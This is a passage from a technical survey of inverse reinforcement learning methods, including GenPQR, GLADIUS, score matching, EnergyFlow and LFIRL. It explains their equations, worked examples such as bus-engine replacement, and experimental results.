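*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises DeepPQR in a method called GenPQR. In place of a single anchor action, the analyst chooses a reference policy μ(a|s) and declares the average reward under it:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

If μ puts all its weight on one action, the normalisation reduces to the anchor. This reference action can vary by state, as when a doctor's standard treatment depends on the diagnosis. If μ is uniform and g = 0, the rewards in each state average zero. With α = 1, the method has three steps.

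*Fit log π.* Any classifier that outputs probabilities will do, including one trained by behaviour cloning.

*Solve a linear Bellman equation.* Find the function M that satisfies

M(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a'|s') M(s',a')].

M is the long-run total reward for taking action a and then following μ, where the reward at each step is log π − g. This makes it a Q-function, but not the expert's soft Q-function. One way to find M is to start with M = 0, use the current M to compute the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fit a new M to those values by regression, and repeat.

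*Subtract the reference average.* The reward is

r(s,a) = M(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) M(s,b) + g(s).

To see why this works, let W(s) be the reference average Σ μ(b|s) M(s,b). Substituting the equation for M into the last line gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − W(s) + γE[W(s')], which is the general formula for rewards that fit the policy, with V = −W. Averaging the last line over μ cancels the two M terms and leaves g(s), so the declared condition also holds. In the bus example, with replacement as the anchor, W(low) is −46.05, matching the earlier V(low).

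Changing the normalisation means changing μ and g and repeating the last two steps. The fitted policy stays the same.

### What makes the estimate inaccurate

The error bound for GenPQR adds the error in the Bellman regressions to the error in log π, and multiplies the latter by a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ). An error in log π at one state also affects the value of every state that leads there. In the bus example, if the analyst estimates the replacement rate at low mileage as 2 percent instead of 1, V(low) drops from 46.05 to 39.12. The rewards for running the engine become 4.72, 5.02 and 3.46, so a medium-mileage engine seems cheaper to run than a low-mileage one.

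The bound also depends on how well the data cover the reference policy. It contains the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), so an anchor that the expert takes 1 percent of the time multiplies the error by up to 10. The data must also include the states reached under μ. Always replacing the engine would keep every bus at low mileage, where this manager hardly ever replaces one. Analysts can reduce the problem by choosing a reference policy closer to what the expert does, provided they have some basis for declaring its average reward.

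Nearly deterministic experts are hard for a different reason. Classifiers usually learn by maximising likelihood, which is not very sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare actions. If the true probability of one of two actions is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, the average log-likelihood is only 0.0014 below its best value. But the logarithm of the rare action's probability is wrong by 2.3, and the reward is computed from that logarithm. The bound multiplies the policy error by 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability of any action, so reducing p from 1 percent to 0.01 percent makes this factor ten times larger. A low temperature reduces p because it makes the expert's second-best actions rare.

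The usual remedy is to clip small probabilities, which prevents extreme logarithms. The GenPQR experiments used a minimum of 1 percent before rescaling. With that minimum, an action taken once in 200 visits looks as unattractive as one taken once in 10,000.

### Experiments against DeepPQR

The experiments use a simulated task from *Deep PQR* with five state variables, five actions and γ = 0.9. The simulated expert is soft-optimal and the anchor's true reward is zero, so both methods' assumptions hold. In the main comparison, both methods use the same estimated policy. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered reward, averaged over 100 random seeds.

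| Trajectories | Anchor's share of actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is large when anchor data are scarce and small when they are plentiful, as expected if the advantage comes from training on transitions from all actions. Adding actions also makes anchor data scarcer. With 2,500 trajectories, going from 5 to 40 actions reduces the number of anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error is above 4, while GenPQR's is below 0.5.

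GenPQR's error also depends on the regression method used for the Bellman step. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories and a cloned policy, its error was 0.37 with a neural network and 1.07 with boosted decision trees, which is worse than DeepPQR's 0.79.

Another experiment replaces the declared anchor reward with measured outcomes. Suppose a hospital has one set of records that lists patients' conditions and treatments, and another that lists conditions and outcomes but not treatments. If the same doctors chose treatments in the same way in both sets, the second set gives the average reward at each state under the expert's policy. GenPQR can use this directly by setting μ = π and g(s) to the average outcome.

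The simulated version had 20 actions and 2,500 behaviour trajectories. With 100 outcome trajectories, the extra data didn't help. The error was 0.452, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with the zero-reward anchor. With 5,000, the error fell to 0.210 and was lower than the anchor version's in all 100 seeds. DeepPQR's error was 2.253. Giving GenPQR the true π and g reduced the error to 0.097, so estimating them accounted for about half of the remaining error.

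### Squared Bellman residuals and GLADIUS

GenPQR fits the policy first and the values afterwards. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025) fit both at once in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. Their method, GLADIUS, trains a single Q-function on two objectives. The first is the likelihood of the expert's actions, which determines the differences in Q between actions in each state. The second is the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action, which determines the level of Q. The reward in this equation is known because the analyst has specified it for the anchor action.

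A natural way to enforce the Bellman equation is to square the gap between its two sides and minimise the average. The trouble is that one side contains an expectation over next states, and each transition in the data shows only one next state. Using that one in place of the expectation gives

E[(g(s) + γV(s') − Q(s,a₀))²] = (g(s) + γE[V(s')] − Q(s,a₀))² + γ²Var(V(s')).

The first term on the right is the squared error that the analyst wants to minimise. The second is an unwanted variance term. If the next state is worth 10 or 14 with equal chance and γ = 0.9, this term is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, even when Q is exactly right. Because V depends on Q, training can lower the total by pushing the estimated values of the possible next states closer together than their true values. More data do not remove this bias. Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would remove it, but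 logs of past behaviour rarely contain such pairs. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero, so there is no bias.

The repeated regressions in GenPQR avoid this particular bias. Each one computes its targets from the previous estimate, which is held fixed, so the noise in the targets does not depend on the function being fitted.

GLADIUS removes the bias by estimating the variance and subtracting it. The variance of V(s') is the smallest average squared error that any prediction of V(s') from the current state and action can achieve. So a second network, ζ(s,a), learns to predict V(s'), and the corrected Bellman loss is

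(g(s) + γV(s') − Q(s,a₀))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a₀))².

Training alternates between updating ζ to improve its predictions and updating Q to reduce the sum of the corrected loss and the likelihood term. After training, ζ(s,a) estimates E[V(s')], so the analyst can estimate the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a) without modelling the transitions.

Rawat and Rust describe the convergence result for GLADIUS as the first global guarantee for a method that minimises mean squared Bellman residuals. The result requires that the networks can represent the true functions and that training stays in a region where the loss is flat only at its minimum. Kang notes that suitable linear models satisfy the second condition, as do very wide neural networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Ordinary networks may not satisfy it. The corrected Bellman term uses only transitions where the expert took the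 anchor action, so, as with DeepPQR, the data provide little information about the level of Q if the expert rarely takes that action.

### Confidence intervals from debiased estimates

An economist estimating how a policy change would affect people's welfare also needs a confidence interval. Flexible machine-learning methods make this difficult because they smooth their estimates to avoid overfitting. This introduces a bias that may shrink too slowly as the sample grows for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid.

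Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* how to correct for this bias when the target is a single number, such as the value of a policy. They first compute the number from the estimated policy and Q-function, then add a correction with two parts. The first part compares the estimated action probabilities with the actions in the data. The second averages the Bellman residuals, giving more weight to states and actions that the policy of interest would visit more often than the expert does.

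The correction cancels the leading part of the bias. The remaining bias depends mostly on squares and products of estimation errors, so if two components are each off by 0.1, their product contributes only about 0.01. The component estimates can therefore converge fairly slowly while the final estimate still has a valid confidence interval.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 97 percent of the time. The value of an agent who re-optimises after a change in the available actions was harder to estimate. The intervals for that value had 94 percent coverage with 10,000 trajectories but only 90 percent with 2,500.

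Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 1987 survey data on 731 illnesses among American workers. On each day of an illness, a worker chose whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The researchers estimated what would happen if workers could not see a doctor in the first three days, and set the reward for working without a visit to zero. The table gives two results for different assumed discount factors, with 95 percent intervals.

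| | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value from the restriction | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.46) | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) |
| Reward for staying home without a visit, first day | 0.18 (−0.08 to 0.43) | 0.46 (0.15 to 0.77) | 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) |

The change in value is positive even though the worker has fewer options, because this measure of value leaves out the payoff from the private shocks (or, in the other account, the entropy bonus), and the restriction reduces that payoff. The estimated change is nearly the same for all three discount factors, but the estimated reward for staying home is much less stable. At γ = 0.90 its interval includes zero, and at γ = 0.99 the estimate is almost five times as large and clearly positive. The intervals cover sampling error for a given discount factor and anchor, but the choice of either can matter more than that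 error.

### When the anchor is wrong

The most serious objection to the whole approach is that a wrong anchor gives a precise but wrong reward. Suppose the anchor's true reward is g(s) + e(s), but the analyst declares g(s). Then the recovered V is too low by an amount δ(s) that satisfies

δ(s) = e(s) + γE[δ(s')|s,a₀],

and each recovered reward is too low by δ(s) − γE[δ(s')|s,a]. This is a shaping term, so no amount of behavioural data from the same environment will reveal the mistake. If e is the same in every state, the mistake only shifts all the rewards by a constant, as with the free engine replacements. If e varies between states, it distorts them.

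Suppose a second analyst of the bus data sets the reward for running an engine to zero at every mileage, which may seem natural because running it leaves things as they are. The table compares the resulting rewards with the earlier ones, after shifting the earlier ones so that running a low-mileage engine earns zero.

| Mileage | Run: fixed replacement cost | Replace: fixed replacement cost | Run: zero running cost | Replace: zero running cost |
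|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | −6.04 | 0 | −4.42 |
| Medium | −0.40 | −6.04 | 0 | −2.61 |
| High | −1.96 | −6.04 | 0 | −1.06 |

Both sets of rewards reproduce the replacement rates of 1, 5 and 20 percent. But the second analyst cannot use higher running costs to explain why the manager replaces worn engines more often, and so must conclude that worn engines are cheaper to replace.

Now suppose the company can only buy used replacement engines, which start at medium mileage, at the same price as before. Under the first set of rewards, the manager's monthly replacement rate for high-mileage engines falls from 20 percent to 6 percent, because a used engine is a worse purchase than a new one. Under the second set, the rate rises to 23 percent, because worn engines are cheap to replace, which makes a used engine the better purchase.

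Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. This is right about behaviour, since either anchor can reproduce any choice probabilities that give every action a positive probability. But the phrase understates how much the assumption matters for interpreting the reward or predicting behaviour in a changed environment. An anchor can imply, for example, that a bus's running costs don't rise with mileage. Repair invoices could show that this is false, but Zurcher's choices alone could not.

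Still, a declared anchor has an advantage over a hidden one, because other people can dispute it and test how much the results depend on it. Trying another anchor requires only another linear solve. The GenPQR and DeepPQR simulations provide no evidence that the declared anchor is safe to assume, because the anchor's true reward in them was zero. The test with outcome data is more useful because it shows how measurements, where available, can replace the declaration.

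In the illness study, the declared anchor requires going to work without seeing a doctor to be equally pleasant in every recorded state of every illness. This is doubtful, since working is presumably worse on a bad day than on a mild one. Some of that difference would appear in the estimated reward for staying home, but not in the estimated change in value from restricting doctor visits, because van der Laan and colleagues compute that change from log π without using the anchor.

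## Matching the score of the policy to recover action preferences

Anchor methods start from a classifier that gives every action a probability. When actions are continuous, as in steering a car or moving a robot arm, the policy is a probability density, and computing log π(a|s) with a flexible model reintroduces the partition function Z(s). The score, which is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action, can be computed without Z(s) and is enough to compare actions within a state.

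### Why the partition function drops out

For a soft-optimal expert, the logarithm of the policy is

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/α − log Z(s).

Z(s) depends only on the state, so differentiating with respect to a, with the state held fixed, removes it:

∇Q(s,a) = α∇log π(a|s).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each dimension of the action. The gradient of log π is called the *score*. It points in the direction in which the likelihood of the expert choosing an action rises fastest, and Q rises fastest in the same direction.

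Subtracting the log-probabilities of two actions also removes Z(s), and the score is the limit of that difference divided by the distance between the actions as they move together. Integrating the score along a path from action b to action a gives Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), as long as the density is positive and differentiable along the path. The score therefore contains the same information as the log-probability differences and leaves the same state-dependent offset undetermined.

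Suppose a driver's steering angle a at a certain bend follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 0.1, and α = 1. Then log π is −(a − m)²/0.02 plus a constant, and its slope, which is also the slope of Q, is −100(a − m). From the mean to one standard deviation above it, the slope falls steadily from 0 to −10, averaging −5, so Q drops by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. For a less steady driver with a standard deviation of 0.2, the slope one standard deviation above the mean is only −5, but Q still drops by 0.5 because the distance is twice as long. With α = 2, the slopes and drops in Q would both double.

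Chen and colleagues use a more general form, in which the bonus is for staying close to a reference policy μ instead of for randomness. The score of μ then has to come off first:

∇Q(s,a) = α[∇log π(a|s) − ∇log μ(a|s)].

A uniform μ has a score of zero, which gives the simpler identity. If μ is instead a normal distribution with the steady driver's mean and a standard deviation of 0.2, its score at m + 0.1 is −2.5. The slope of Q there is then −7.5 instead of −10, because a quarter of the driver's score comes from the reference policy rather than from the driver's preferences.

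### Score matching

Estimating the slope of an unknown density looks harder than estimating the density. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, showed that it can be easier. The method fits a model's slope ψ(a) to the true slope ψ*(a) by minimising

J = ½E[(ψ(a) − ψ*(a))²],

where the average runs over the observed actions. The difficulty is that nobody knows ψ*. Multiplying out the square gives ½ψ², a cross term −ψψ*, and a term that doesn't involve the model and so doesn't matter. If p is the true density, then ψ* = p′/p, so the average of ψψ* is the integral of ψp′. Integration by parts turns this into minus the integral of ψ′p, provided that pψ goes to zero at both ends. The objective becomes

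J = E[ψ′(a) + ½ψ(a)²] + constant,

with a sum over dimensions if the action has several. The unknown slope has gone, and what remains is an average that anyone can compute from recorded actions and the model.

For the steady driver, let the model's slope be ψ = −k(a − m). Then ψ′ = −k, the average of ψ² is 0.01k², and J is −k + 0.005k² plus the constant. J is smallest at k = 100, the correct value. Without the −k term, it would be smallest at k = 0, which gives a flat density. The −k term favours a sharp peak where the data lie.

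For Gaussian models, score matching gives exactly the maximum-likelihood estimate in every sample. Hyvärinen also compared the two methods on a four-variable model with a known partition function Z. Score matching had slightly larger errors than maximum likelihood when the model was correct and slightly smaller ones when its shape was slightly wrong, so avoiding Z lost little accuracy in that comparison.

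The term ψ′, a second derivative of the log-density, takes the most computation. Computing it exactly for a neural network requires roughly one extra pass per action dimension at every training step.

### Predicting added noise

In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a way around the second derivative, called *denoising score matching*. Take a recorded action a and add Gaussian noise to it, ã = a + σε, where ε is a standard normal draw and σ sets the amount. The density of the noisy actions is an average of bell curves, one centred on each possible original action. Its score is the average slope of those curves, weighted by how likely each original action is given the noisy one. The slope of a single bell curve is −(ã − a)/σ², which equals −ε/σ. So

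score of the noisy actions at ã = −E[ε | ã]/σ.

The programmer added the noise, so ε is known for every training example and can serve as an ordinary regression target. A network trained to predict ε from ã by minimizing squared error learns the average E[ε | ã], and dividing its output by −σ gives the score.

Suppose the noise has the same spread as the steady driver's steering, σ = 0.1, and the noisy action is m + 0.1. The best guess is that half of the displacement came from the driver and half from the noise, so the predicted ε is 0.5 and the estimated score is −0.5/0.1 = −5. The driver's own score at that angle is −10. The estimate is smaller in magnitude because it is the score of the noisy actions, which are more spread out than the originals. With σ = 0.01, the same calculation gives −9.9, which is close to the true score, but the network must then learn an average ε of about 0.1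 from draws with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by σ also multiplies any error in its prediction by 100.

A diffusion policy trains on this regression at many noise levels. To choose an action, it starts from pure noise and uses the score at each level to remove a little of the noise. A diffusion policy trained to imitate an expert therefore already provides an estimate of the expert's score, which Chen and colleagues use to recover the reward.

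*Learning a Diffusion Model Policy from Rewards via Q-Score Matching* (2023) uses the identity in the opposite direction, by estimating Q and training the policy's score towards ∇Q. Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, object that this target is correct only when the noise is close to zero, because noisy actions don't have probability proportional to exp(Q/α). They instead draw candidate clean actions around each noisy one, weight them by exp(Q/α), and take the weighted average of the noise that each candidate implies. Dividing the weights by their sum cancels the partition function.

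The objection applies equally to inference. Chen and colleagues equate the score at every noise level with the slope of a single Q-function. For the steady driver, the score at m + 0.1 is −9.9 with σ = 0.01, −5 with σ = 0.1 and −1 with σ = 0.3. One Q-function fitted to all three would be too flat.

### Energy-based imitation learning

Researchers used denoising score matching to obtain rewards before diffusion policies became common. Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, proposed a two-stage method, EBIL, that they had first released in 2020. The first stage adds noise to recorded state-action pairs and trains a scalar energy E(s,a) by minimising

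‖x − y + σ²∇E(y)‖²,

where x is the original pair and y the noisy one. The second stage freezes the energy and runs reinforcement learning with −E as the reward. One full reinforcement-learning run is still necessary, but the reward no longer changes while the policy trains, so the reward-policy loop is gone.

EBIL doesn't recover Q, even up to an arbitrary offset. Its energy describes how often the expert is found in each state *and* takes each action there, so

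−E(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log ρ(s) + constant,

where ρ(s) is the discounted frequency with which the expert visits state s. The slope with respect to the action is still the policy's score, but the level now includes the frequency of the state. Every action in a state that the expert visits 100 times as often as another gets an extra 4.6, the logarithm of 100. This helps with imitation, because it draws the learner back to places where the expert spends time. It is misleading as an account of the expert's aims. A driver who queues at the same toll booth every evening would appear to like the toll booth.

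Liu and colleagues tested EBIL on simulated control tasks with four demonstrations each. When the demonstrations came from an imperfect expert, EBIL scored 2,335 on a two-legged walking task, compared with 329 for generative adversarial imitation learning. On a hopping task, EBIL scored 1,041 and the adversarial method scored 1,673. With better demonstrations, three adversarial methods beat EBIL on both tasks, while EBIL did best on a simpler lunar-landing task.

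They also found that a half-trained energy sometimes produced better policies than a fully trained one. The half-trained energy was smoother, whereas the fully trained one gave hardly any guidance away from the demonstrations. A more accurate density estimate can therefore be a worse training signal, so the learner's performance is a poor measure of the reward's accuracy.

### A relative reward from two diffusion models

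Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, compare an expert with somebody else. They train one diffusion model on an expert's trajectories and another, the base model, on undirected or low-reward behaviour. A third network ρ(τ), which takes a whole trajectory τ as input, then learns to satisfy

∇ρ(τ) = score of the expert model − score of the base model.

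Neither partition function appears. With perfect scores, ρ equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two trajectory densities, up to an additive constant. Nuti and colleagues call ρ the *relative reward* and build it as an average of per-step terms so that it also gives a value for a single state and action. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels, so queuing at a toll booth adds nothing to ρ if both groups of drivers do it equally often.

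Reading ρ as the expert's total reward requires assuming that expert trajectories are base trajectories reweighted by the exponential of their reward, which is a stronger assumption than soft optimality. Reweighting whole trajectories also makes lucky starting points and transitions more common, though an expert may control neither. But the method leaves only one unknown constant in total, instead of one per state, because the gradient covers the states in a trajectory as well as the actions.

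The main test used a ball that rolls through two-dimensional mazes. The base model learned from trips between random points, and each of 32 expert models learned from trips to one fixed goal. The learned reward peaked at the true goal in 78 percent of cases, averaged over five random seeds. This is better evidence about rewards than imitation scores, because the true goal is known. In a second test, the researchers used the relative reward to steer weak models for three simulated robots. The average score increased from 27.8 to 32.4, mostly because of one robot whose score rose from 28.2 to 38.4.

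### EnergyFlow

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, go back to a single expert and to the action alone. Their method, EnergyFlow, changes what the network in a diffusion policy outputs. An ordinary diffusion policy outputs a vector, with one number per action dimension. EnergyFlow outputs a single number, the energy E(s,a), and differentiates it to get the vector:

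estimated score = −∇E(s,a).

If this matches the score of a soft-optimal expert, integrating both sides gives

E(s,a) = −Q(s,a)/α + c(s),

where c(s) is the state-dependent offset. Within a state, the action with the lowest energy has the highest Q.

The reason for using a scalar is that an arbitrary vector field need not be the gradient of any function. Consider actions with two dimensions, x and y, and a field that points anticlockwise around the origin, (−y, x). Take three actions evenly spaced anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1. Integrating the field along the straight line from the first action to the second gives +0.87, so the second seems better by that amount. The lines from the second to the third and from the third back to the first also give +0.87 each. Each action therefore seems better than the one before it, all the way round the circle, which no Q-function can reproduce.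 The implied difference between two actions also depends on the path between them.

An estimated score can contain some rotation as error, although a true score has none. This can't happen when actions have one dimension, because any continuous slope then integrates to a function. Nuti and colleagues correct the error after training by fitting the closest gradient field. EnergyFlow prevents it from the start by modeling the score as the gradient of a scalar, which always integrates to zero around a closed path.

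Training repeats a short sequence of steps. Draw a state and an action from the demonstrations, choose a noise level σ between 0.01 and 10, and form the noisy action ã = a + σε. Compute the energy's gradient at ã by automatic differentiation, and adjust the network to reduce

σ²‖−∇E(s,ã,σ) + ε/σ‖² = ‖ε − σ∇E(s,ã,σ)‖².

The right-hand form is the noise-prediction regression again, with σ∇E as the prediction. The factor σ² keeps the loss on a similar scale at all noise levels. The loss contains a derivative of the network, so training has to differentiate twice. Ji and colleagues therefore use smooth activation functions. The energy takes the noise level as an input, which avoids fitting one Q-function to several different slopes. To use the energy as a reward, they evaluate it close to the lowest noise level, where the identity is most accurate.

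In the experiments, the network takes a sequence of 16 future actions as input, so the energy ranks short plans rather than single actions. The theorem still applies if the expert chooses whole plans with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), but a person who corrects a movement halfway through does not choose this way.

### How errors in the score affect preferences

Suppose the estimated score is never wrong by more than η, at any action. Then for two actions a and a′ in the same state, the error in their energy difference is at most

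η‖a − a′‖.

To prove this, Ji and colleagues integrate the score along the straight line between the two actions. The error at each point is at most η, so the total error is at most η times the length of the line. For the steady driver, the true energy difference between the mean and a point one standard deviation (0.1) away is 0.5. If η = 1, the error is at most 0.1, so the estimated difference lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and ranks the two actions correctly. If η = 6, the error could be as large as 0.6, which exceeds the true difference, so the ranking could be reversed.

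The result requires the error bound η to hold at any action, but training controls only the *average* squared error near the demonstrations. That average can be small even if the errors are large where the expert seldom acts, and the line between two good actions may pass through such a region. Ji and colleagues call the assumption mild, arguing that networks with bounded weights cannot change too abruptly. That may guarantee a finite η over a bounded set of actions, but η could still be too large for the result to be useful in practice.

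A second theorem, on generalisation, bounds the Rademacher complexity of each class of functions, which measures how easily the class can fit random noise. For unrestricted vector fields, the bound grows with the square root of the number of action dimensions, d. For gradients of a scalar, d is replaced by a constant L that limits the slopes of the network's internal features. The second bound is not necessarily smaller, because L sums these slopes over all the action dimensions and so may itself grow with √d. Even a smaller upper bound would not prove that the complexity is lower. Ji and colleagues extend the argument to unfamiliar situations, but the resulting bound includes a term for the difference between training and test conditions, which more data do not reduce.

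### Imitation results

Ji and colleagues compared EnergyFlow with *Diffusion Policy*, the standard method of this type, on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. They used three random seeds for RoboMimic and five for Meta-World. Both methods used the same main network, but EnergyFlow had a scalar output and Diffusion Policy had a vector output. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | Diffusion Policy | EnergyFlow |
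|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic | Lift a cube | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Move a can | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| | Fit a nut on a peg | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| | Pass a hammer between two arms | 85.9 | 89.4 |
| | Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 77.2 | 84.2 |
| | Average | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| Meta-World | Press a button | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Open a drawer | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| | Align a nut with a peg | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| | Pick from a bin | 89.6 | 90.9 |
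| | Hammer a nail | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| | Average | 90.7 | 92.5 |

The hardest task in each set accounts for more than half of the average gain. On the drawer, bin and hammer tasks, the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. EnergyFlow also lost less performance than Diffusion Policy when the researchers moved objects further from their usual starting positions, as the generalisation argument predicts. But the two methods differ in their noise schedules and how they generate actions, as well as in their outputs, so the scalar energy may not explain the whole advantage.

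The scalar adds little computation time when the policy runs. On the nut-and-peg task from RoboMimic, EnergyFlow took 11.4 milliseconds per decision. Diffusion Policy took 9.1 milliseconds with 20 denoising steps and had a success rate of 90.4 percent. With 100 steps, it took 32.4 milliseconds and had a success rate of 93.5 percent. On a physical robot arm, EnergyFlow succeeded in every trial of two tasks after ten demonstrations of each, but Ji and colleagues give no figures for another method on that robot.

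EBIL averaged only about 61 percent on each benchmark. This is weak evidence about the original method, because Ji and colleagues trained its energy adversarially against a changing policy, which the two-stage design was meant to avoid.

These results show that forcing the score to be a gradient does not harm imitation and may help it, but not that the energy equals −Q/α. A policy needs only a good enough gradient along the path from noise to a sensible action, and can succeed even if the energy differences between other actions are badly wrong. Diffusion Policy reaches 91 percent without representing a reward. The RoboMimic demonstrations come from people whose true Q-functions are unknown, so the energy can't be checked against them. A direct test would use a simulated soft-optimal expert with a known Q-function, as the GenPQR experiments did for discrete actions. Ji and colleagues also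 train new policies with a centred version of the energy as the reward, which tests the energy's usefulness more directly, but not its accuracy.

### Discrete actions

The score is undefined when actions are discrete. If the expert chooses between a motorway and a back road, no action lies between them, so log π has no slope there. Hyvärinen (2007) notes that basic score matching requires a differentiable density over continuous variables, and proposes a related method for binary ones. Liu and colleagues suggest representing discrete inputs as points in a continuous space, which makes the derivative computable. But the points in between don't correspond to anything the expert could have done, so the demonstrations don't determine the slope there.

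Discrete actions don't need the score, because the log-probability differences that the anchor methods start from give the differences in Q without integrating along a path. The same subtraction works for continuous actions when the policy has a density that is easy to evaluate, such as a Gaussian. Dong and colleagues point out that diffusion policies don't provide such a density, because they represent the distribution only through its score.

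Many robots combine continuous and discrete actions. An arm's joint velocities are continuous, but its gripper may only be open or closed in the demonstrations. An analyst can use the score to tell whether the arm should have moved slightly faster. But to compare closing the gripper with leaving it open, they would have to either integrate the score through half-closed positions that the expert never used, or model the gripper separately and subtract two log-probabilities.

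## Recovering values and then a reward from the score in three stages

A score ranks the actions within a state, and Ji and colleagues stop there. A reward also requires comparisons between states, because r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] includes the expected value of the next state. Chen and colleagues argue that a full reward can be recovered from a diffusion policy's score without training a policy against that reward. Their method, Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning (LFIRL), recovers Q and V up to a state-dependent offset, then chooses the offset, then computes the reward. Each stage runs once, on the frozen output of the previous stage, so there is no reward-policy loop.

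LFIRL needs both the expert's demonstrations and trajectories from a reference policy μ, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. Training doesn't interact with the environment, but someone must have run the reference policy there beforehand.

### Fitting Q to the score

The Q-network Q̂ trains on the sum of two terms. The first is

E‖estimated score − ∇log μ − ∇Q̂/α‖²,

which matches the network's slope to the score of the diffusion policy, after removing the part of the score that comes from the reference policy. Chen and colleagues evaluate it at expert actions with a little noise added. The noise has to be small, since the score of very noisy actions is flatter than the expert's own. When they multiplied the noise by eight in the smallest of their test mazes, the success rate of policies trained on the recovered reward fell from 98 to 68 percent.

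The second term is a margin. For an expert action a and a slightly perturbed copy ã, the loss adds

λ max(0, ξ − [Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,ã)]),

which is zero only if the expert action beats its neighbour by at least ξ. Chen and colleagues include it because the slopes provide no direct supervision of the values.

But soft optimality doesn't imply the margin, and can contradict it. Suppose α = 1, ξ = 1 and the steady driver's steering angle has a standard deviation of 0.1. We can compare each of the driver's actual angles with one that is 0.1 to the left or right. Under the driver's exact Q-function, the neighbour is better in 31 percent of these pairs, because a soft-optimal driver often steers a little off the best angle. In another 38 percent, the driver's angle is better by less than the margin of 1. The margin term therefore penalises the correct Q-function on 69 percent of the pairs. The margin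 would be sensible for an expert who always took the best action, but Q can't be recovered from such an expert's score.

An exact match of the slopes would recover the expert's Q up to a state-dependent offset, but the margin pulls training away from that match. Success also depends heavily on the size of the margin, ξ. In the smallest maze, the success rate was 98 percent with ξ = 1, but 57 percent with 0.5 and 61 percent with 2. An analyst who didn't already know the task would have no success rate to use for tuning ξ.

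### Gumbel regression

The next step is to compute V from Q̂. With continuous actions this means an integral over exp(Q̂/α), the partition function that the score had avoided. LFIRL estimates it by minimising a loss over a single number v at each state:

ℓ(v) = E_μ[exp((Q̂ − v)/α) − (Q̂ − v)/α − 1],

where the average runs over actions drawn from μ. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to v:

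ℓ′(v) = (1/α){1 − E_μ[exp((Q̂ − v)/α)]}.

This is zero when the average of exp((Q̂ − v)/α) equals 1. The factor exp(−v/α) doesn't depend on the action, so it comes out of the average, which leaves

v = α log E_μ[exp(Q̂/α)].

The second derivative is an average of exponentials divided by α², so it is positive and the loss has only one minimum. A squared error would give the plain average of Q̂, but this loss gives the log-sum-exp because it is lopsided. An action whose Q is 3α above v adds 16.1 to the loss, while one 3α below adds only 2.0, so the minimum sits closer to the high values.

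For the driver with Q-values of −20 and −22 and α = 2, a uniform μ gives v = −20.76. At that value the two exponentials are 1.46 and 0.54, which average 1. This v is 1.39 lower than the soft value of −19.37 in the earlier calculation. The gap is α log 2, because this formula averages the exponentials for the two roads instead of summing them. If every state has the same number of actions, the gap only shifts the reward by a constant.

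Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) introduced the loss in *Extreme Q-Learning*, for ordinary reinforcement learning with known rewards. Q-learning repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates, and the maximum of many noisy quantities tends towards a Gumbel distribution. They measured the errors of a standard algorithm on a simulated running task and found them skewed, closer to a Gumbel than to a normal distribution. Maximum likelihood under Gumbel noise (flipped left to right) gives the loss above, which they named Gumbel regression. LFIRL doesn't rely on this assumption about errors. Q̂ is frozen while V trains, so the derivative alone justifies the loss.

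Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential makes the loss hard to optimise, and *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) proposes approximating it with a polynomial. Large action spaces are a further problem. One of the LFIRL experiments uses a simulated hand with 24 action dimensions, each running from −1 to 1, according to the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Pen* documentation. If the expert's action in each dimension were normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true v would be about 50α below the highest Q. But a million uniformly drawn actions would probably include none with a Q within 100α of the highest. The estimate of v can't exceed the highest Q in the sample, so it would then be at least 50α too low. An error of the same size in every state would be harmless, but one that varied between states would distort the reward.

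When learning from a fixed dataset, Garg and colleagues take μ to be the policy that produced the data, so they evaluate Q only on actions in the dataset. LFIRL lacks this safeguard because it fits Q̂ around the expert's actions and then averages exp(Q̂/α) over actions from a different policy, where the exponential amplifies any overestimate.

### Choosing the offset

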